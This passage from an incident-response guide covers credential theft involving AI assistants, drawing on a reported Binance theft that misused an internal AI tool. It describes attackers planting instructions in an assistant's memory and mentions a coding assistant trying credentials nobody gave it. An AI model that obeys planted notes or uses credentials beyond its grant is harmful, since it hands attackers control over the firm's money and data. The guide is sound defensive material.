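On 29 October, the attackers logged on to C's computer between 17:15 and 19:56, started a container with A's credentials and ran a malicious script. The transfers began at 20:05, which Onchain Diary mistakenly gives as the login time. In the first four minutes, five internet-connected wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the first transactions were worth almost $400 million, and $1.4 billion in bitcoin followed.

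Binance found no sign that the attackers had copied a wallet's private key. They got its own signing service to approve the transfers, a kind of misuse that a credential broker cannot prevent. They also got the service to sign an authorisation that let their program move money out of an Ethereum wallet.

Binance suspended withdrawals, but some transfers still went through, presumably because the attackers' program did not need the ordinary withdrawal system. The wallet divided its signing power among several parties, so no single key could cancel the authorisation. Staff had to work out how to cancel it while the money was leaving. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the last transfer was at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. Binance cancelled the authorisation 14 minutes later.

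Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses. The findings may still change. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that three outside companies are reviewing Binance's security.

### Which step would have broken the chain?

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element of the Binance hack was the attackers' use of Binance's own AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal describes the rest as familiar, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," Segal says. This fits the published timeline, but Segal has no inside knowledge of the case. Binance has not explained what the tool did,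 so outsiders can't tell whether the attackers needed it or just found it convenient.

| Stage | Precaution | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| September | Engineers run strangers' code only on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that they delete afterwards) | The malware never reaches B's work computer |
| 20 October | The AI tool can't reach other engineers' computers | The attackers need another route to A and C |
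| 20 to 29 October | A's computer also holds a fake deployment token that sets off an alarm | Up to nine days' warning, if the attackers try it |
| 29 October, before 20:05 | Each deployment needs approval on a separate physical device | The attackers can't start the container, even with A's token |
| 29 October, after 20:05 | Staff have a tested way to cancel wallet authorisations | The theft still happens, but ends sooner |

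Requiring approval on a separate device looks like the best safeguard, because it works even if nobody has noticed the attackers. The device has to be separate because the attackers controlled two engineers' computers and could have used one to approve a request made from the other. LiteLLM had a similar rule and relaxed it in the week that attackers published a tampered release.

A tested way to cancel authorisations could have saved a lot of money. About $4.5 billion of the losses came after the first $400 million and the $1.4 billion in bitcoin. The saving would have been smaller if much of that $4.5 billion left in the first few minutes.

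Segal also recommends promising staff in advance that they won't be punished for reporting a mistake made while job hunting. To report a suspicion, someone in B's position has to admit to interviewing elsewhere on a company laptop. Segal doesn't claim that having to admit this delayed anything at Binance, but the imaginary firm could make the promise without spending anything, and could extend it to anyone who pastes a key into the chat.

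### An inventory of credentials

The plan begins with a list of every credential, including who is responsible for each one and how to revoke it. The firm should keep a copy on paper, because an attacker on the office computer could read or delete a file.

| Credential | Who revokes it | How | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments key | Bookkeeper | Delete it on the payment service's website | Refunds from the web shop |
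| Mailbox token | Owner | Withdraw the assistant's access and sign out every session | Nothing, but staff have to sign in again |
| File storage token | Owner | Withdraw the assistant's access | Nothing |
| Code host key | Programmer | Remove the matching public key | Automatic software tests |
| Customer database password | The person who maintains the office computer | Change it in the database | Three other programs that use the same password |
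| Calendar token | Owner | Withdraw the assistant's access | Nothing |

Each row also needs a deputy, in case the person responsible is away or under suspicion. The list should include the key for the model provider and staff logins to the assistant. The last step for each credential is to try the old one and confirm that it fails. LiteLLM's staff marked their leaked master key for revocation, but for more than four months nobody checked whether it had been revoked.

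The list can also be incomplete. Synergetic Solutions' *The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026) is a script for a tabletop exercise, in which a team talks through an invented incident. In the script, a small company uses an agent called Harbor to answer hotels' support tickets. Company policy requires replacing credentials like Harbor's every 90 days, but nobody ever put Harbor's on the rotation list. When an engineer finally goes to revoke it, the engineer finds two credentials with the same name. The second was created 11 days earlier from the account of a contractor who had left in the spring. To find a credential like that, a company has to compare its list with the list of active credentials at each service.

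### Decoy credentials and other alarms

A decoy credential looks real but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it alerts the owner. The firm could put one in the configuration file beside the real keys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so an alert probably means someone has copied the file.

Suppose the file holds six real keys and two decoys, and a thief tries them in random order. The chance of an alert is 25% after the first key, 64% after the third and 100% once the thief has tried them all. Thieves tested some of the keys stolen in October 2026 within 30 minutes, so the alert could come quickly. If the firm has moved its real keys to a broker, every key left in the file can be a decoy, and the first attempt would then trigger an alert.

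Decoy keys are even more useful in the conversation history, because the firm can't tell when someone reads a stolen copy. A thief who searches the copy for keys may try the decoy, which would set off an alert. If each store held a different decoy, the alert would also show which store had leaked.

A careful attacker may recognise a decoy credential, and one who wants only the conversations may never try it. A decoy can also cause a false alarm if a coding assistant that reads every setting it can find tries the decoy itself. That alarm is still useful because it shows that the agent uses credentials nobody gave it.

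Other alarms can watch for unusual use of real credentials, such as a login from a new address or a very large export. Binance's first alert was triggered by large transfers, so it came when the money was already leaving. The attackers had logged on to C's computer up to three hours earlier. In Synergetic Solutions' script, a thief exports every hotel's guest records at 1:10 a.m. through a function that Harbor has never used. The company learns of a problem seven hours later, when a hotel complains about changed bookings.

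### A way to stop the agent

The stop control has to be outside the agent, because an attacker who runs the agent could ignore or disable a control inside it. It should work without the office computer, cover scheduled jobs as well as conversations, and be available to more than one person. If the firm uses a broker, it can block the assistant there.

Pausing the assistant is better than deleting it, since its memory and files are evidence. The firm still has to revoke the credentials. Binance's experience suggests that firms should also check whether an attacker could get the same result by a route that any given stop control doesn't cover.

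Other companies hold some of the agent's data, and the firm can't switch off their systems. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column on the Binance theft, advises companies to agree with AI suppliers beforehand on how soon the suppliers must report an incident and which records they must provide.

### What to revoke first

Revoking six credentials takes time, and an attacker can use the ones at the end of the queue while the firm deals with the others. The best order depends on how much each credential could cost per minute and how long it takes to revoke. Dividing the cost by the time gives a priority, and the highest number goes first. These figures are invented:

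| Credential | Expected loss per minute | Minutes to revoke | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $50 | 2 | 25 |
| Mailbox | $60 | 5 | 12 |
| File storage | $20 | 5 | 4 |
| Code host | $15 | 5 | 3 |
| Customer database | $40 | 20 | 2 |
| Calendar | $1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The mailbox has the highest loss per minute because an attacker can use it to reset the passwords of other accounts. The firm still revokes the payments key first, because that delays everything else by only two minutes. The database comes late because changing its password means updating three other programs. The expected loss in this order is about $2,500, compared with about $4,600 if the firm worked down its original list, which starts with the mailbox and ends with payments.

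As an exception to the rule, the mailbox must come before any account that can be reset through it, whatever the numbers are. Otherwise the attacker could undo the firm's work by requesting another reset email. The payment service can safely go before the mailbox because it also requires a code from the owner's phone.

After its October breach, which began with credentials in old traces, Cursor followed a similar order. It deactivated the key it had given to Fireworks, then rotated the exposed credentials it had found, starting with the riskiest. Next, it rotated every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think anyone had stolen. It also asked the issuers to revoke customers' exposed keys, which gave some protection to customers who were slow to read their email.

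Replacing everything is sensible when investigators can't be sure what the attacker has seen, but it is disruptive. Cursor switched off more services than the evidence required, which interrupted some of its features, and reviewed each internal service before restoring it. Cursor last saw attacker activity on 1 November, and blocked it.

The response may still have been too slow at one point. Cursor's account mentions the discovery of the intrusion before it mentions the tampered extension of 29 October. If the events happened in that order, the attacker published the extension with a credential that Cursor had not yet revoked. Cursor has since limited where its credentials work, so a thief can't use them from just any computer. Unlike Binance, Cursor was dealing mostly with ordinary keys that it already knew how to cancel.

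### Saving the evidence

Revoking a credential can destroy information about the thief. For example, some services stop showing a token's active sessions once it is revoked. In Synergetic Solutions' script, the team has to decide whether to revoke both of Harbor's credentials immediately or first record who created the second one and where it has been used.

The firm should save each service's access log, the list of active sessions, and the assistant's notes, instructions and traces. Saving one log might take a minute, so one person can save each log just before another person revokes that service's credentials. If saving takes longer, the firm should revoke the payments key without waiting for the log.

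The assistant's own log is not enough, because it lists only what the assistant did. A thief who has copied a key can use it from another computer without leaving an entry there. Harbor's log begins at 2:40 a.m. with the first of 214 changes to hotels' records. The log of the system Harbor connects to shows somebody using the same credential an hour and a half earlier, from an address outside the company's cloud. Together, the two logs make a stolen key a more likely explanation than a confused agent.

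Attackers may also delete logs. Greig reports that the Binance attackers removed traces of their first break-in. The firm should therefore copy log entries to a separate system as they are written, using an account that can add entries but can't change old ones.

### Rebuilding memory and instructions

New credentials don't help much if the assistant still has an attacker's instructions in its notes. A planted note saying that the owner has approved a $90 refund would work just as well with the new payments key. The firm has to check the assistant's memory before reconnecting the assistant to anything.

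The standing instructions and tool settings are easier to deal with because they change rarely. The firm can keep dated copies elsewhere, compare them with the current versions, and restore a copy from before the break-in.

However, the imaginary firm may not know when the break-in happened. The Binance attackers had compromised B's computer at least four weeks before the theft. After an intrusion that long, restoring yesterday's backup would also restore the planted note.

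Notes also change every day, so going back two months would lose useful ones. If the assistant saves ten notes a day and an intrusion lasts 30 working days, somebody has to check 300 notes, which takes 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. Checking is much easier if each note records its date, the conversation it came from and whether its content came from an employee or an outside message. The firm can discard any note it can't trace.

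The assistant should not check its own notes, because it might follow the instructions it is looking for. A separate model with no tools could pick out suspicious notes, but a person should decide which to keep. The conversation history also needs checking if the attacker could write to it, since the assistant may look up a false message as readily as a real one.

Finally, the firm should install the assistant on a clean computer instead of cleaning the old one. Removing the visible malware may leave the attacker a hidden way back in, as it could with Cursor's tampered extension. Binance rebuilt its internal AI tool, the tool's access controls, and the wallet system.

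### What users need to know

Cancelling a stolen credential works because a service checks it each time someone uses it. But once a thief has learned from the conversation history that someone has hospital infusions or that the Leeds shop is closing, the firm has no way to stop them from using that knowledge. Deleting the firm's copy of the history doesn't help either, and it takes away the staff's best means of checking what they had said.

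In the Binance theft, the company replaced A's computer and credentials in June, but the attackers still knew who A was, and four months later they took over the replacement computer. Binance's partners could freeze some of the stolen money, but stolen information can't be recovered that way.

A notice should therefore help people prepare for what a thief might do with the information. It should list the conversations or emails the thief may have, their dates, and any keys the recipient has to replace. It should also state what the firm still doesn't know, and warn that a fraudster may quote true details from those conversations or emails.

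The people affected include many who never used the assistant. Mrs Okoro's emails are in the traces, so the sales manager might tell her:

> Someone broke into a computer that held our emails with you, including your invoice dispute and the time of Friday's call. We don't yet know whether they copied the emails. Our bank details have not changed. If anyone asks you to pay a different account, please ring the number on your last paper invoice.

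The firm should not send this from the shared mailbox until it has removed the attacker's access. A phone call is better, at least for customers with unpaid invoices.

Staff need to be notified privately, since colleagues could soon work out whose medical appointments had leaked. Each person should be able to look through a saved copy of their own conversations and ask for help without explaining the contents to everyone. They should know that an extortion email may follow, and that they can take it to the owner or the police instead of paying.

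An early notice is often incomplete. Binance's first statement said only that the incident "may involve" one laptop. Four days later, the company described three compromised engineers. Because the first statement was cautious, Binance could add to it without withdrawing it. Cursor published a notice the day after the tampered extension appeared, with signs of infection and scripts for checking a computer, and gave a fuller account two weeks later.

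The law may also set a deadline for reporting a breach. In Britain, where the firm has its Leeds shop, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data that puts people at risk.

### Rehearsing the first 24 hours

The firm can rehearse all this with an invented incident. Suppose that it still has one assistant, six credentials in a file on the office computer and a year of conversations. It has no broker, but it has made the inventory and planted a decoy. The exercise begins on a Tuesday morning:

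| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | An alert reports that someone has tried the decoy key. The owner takes charge, and the bookkeeper starts a timed record of every decision |
| 9:05 | The owner phones the staff, because the attacker may be reading the mailbox. The person who maintains the office computer pauses the assistant and disconnects the machine from the network, but leaves it switched on |
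| 9:10 to 9:52 | Using clean laptops, the staff revoke the six credentials in the planned order. The programmer saves each service's log just beforehand |
| 10:00 | The owner replaces the key for the model provider and everybody's login to the assistant |
| 11:00 | The programmer compares the logs and finds that someone exported the customer database at 3 a.m. The assistant's log has no such request |
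| 12:00 | The staff assume that the thief has the conversations too. They search a saved copy for keys and find the courier's, so the bookkeeper asks the courier to revoke it |
| 13:00 | The sales manager warns the suppliers whose logins were in the spreadsheet |
| 14:00 | The owner tells the staff privately. The sales manager phones Mrs Okoro and other customers with unpaid invoices |
| 16:00 | The owner calls a lawyer, the insurer and the police, and writes down when the 72 hours end |
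| 18:00 | An outside investigator copies the office computer's memory and disk |
| 20:00 | The staff install the assistant on a new computer with checked instructions and no old notes |
| Overnight | The assistant stays off. Alerts watch for anyone trying the old credentials |
| 8:00 | The programmer tries all six old credentials and confirms that they fail |
| 9:00 | The assistant gets access to the calendar only. The owner sends a second notice with what the firm has learned |

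The hardest decision, at 9:05, is whether to stop the assistant. Stopping it interrupts useful work and may warn the attacker, while leaving it on could reveal what else the attacker controls, such as a second infected computer the firm would otherwise miss.

The staff have about 30 conversations an hour with the assistant. If each saves five minutes of work at $30 an hour, an hour without it costs $75. If all six credentials are live, the invented losses total $186 a minute, or $11,160 an hour. On these figures, pausing the assistant for an hour is worth it even if only about one alarm in 150 is real, provided that the pause prevents the loss. Replacing credentials takes more work, so the firm might want stronger evidence first, such as a thief using a decoy.

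Watching the attacker would have to be worth more than $11,160 an hour. Suppose missing a second infected computer would cost $20,000, and an hour of watching raises the chance of finding it from 50% to 80%. That hour is worth 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000, so the firm should stop the attacker first. The loss rate would fall as the attacker ran out of things to take, but most of the damage would be done by then.

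The answer changes once the firm has revoked everything except the calendar token. Watching the attacker then costs $60 an hour on the same figures, though the attacker may also learn about the staff's appointments. A large company with trained investigators might do this, or give the attacker a copy of the agent that can see only invented data. The imaginary firm has nobody who knows how to watch an intruder, so it would probably learn little. Its customers would also be entitled to ask why it let the attacker keep access.

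A rehearsal should include real work as well as discussion. The programmer could replace the customer database password one quiet evening and time it. If it takes two hours instead of 20 minutes, the firm needs to give the other programs their own passwords before an attack. Restoring the assistant from its backup would show whether the backup works.

The person leading the exercise should also let the staff believe a wrong explanation for a while. In Synergetic Solutions' script, the team first thinks that a customer's ticket confused Harbor, because its wording could have led the agent to change other hotels' bookings. Then somebody notices that the model's provider released an update the evening before, and an engineer starts writing to customers about the update. The team sees the 1:10 a.m. export only after an hour. A team that keeps separate lists of what it knows and what it suspects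 is less likely to send that letter.
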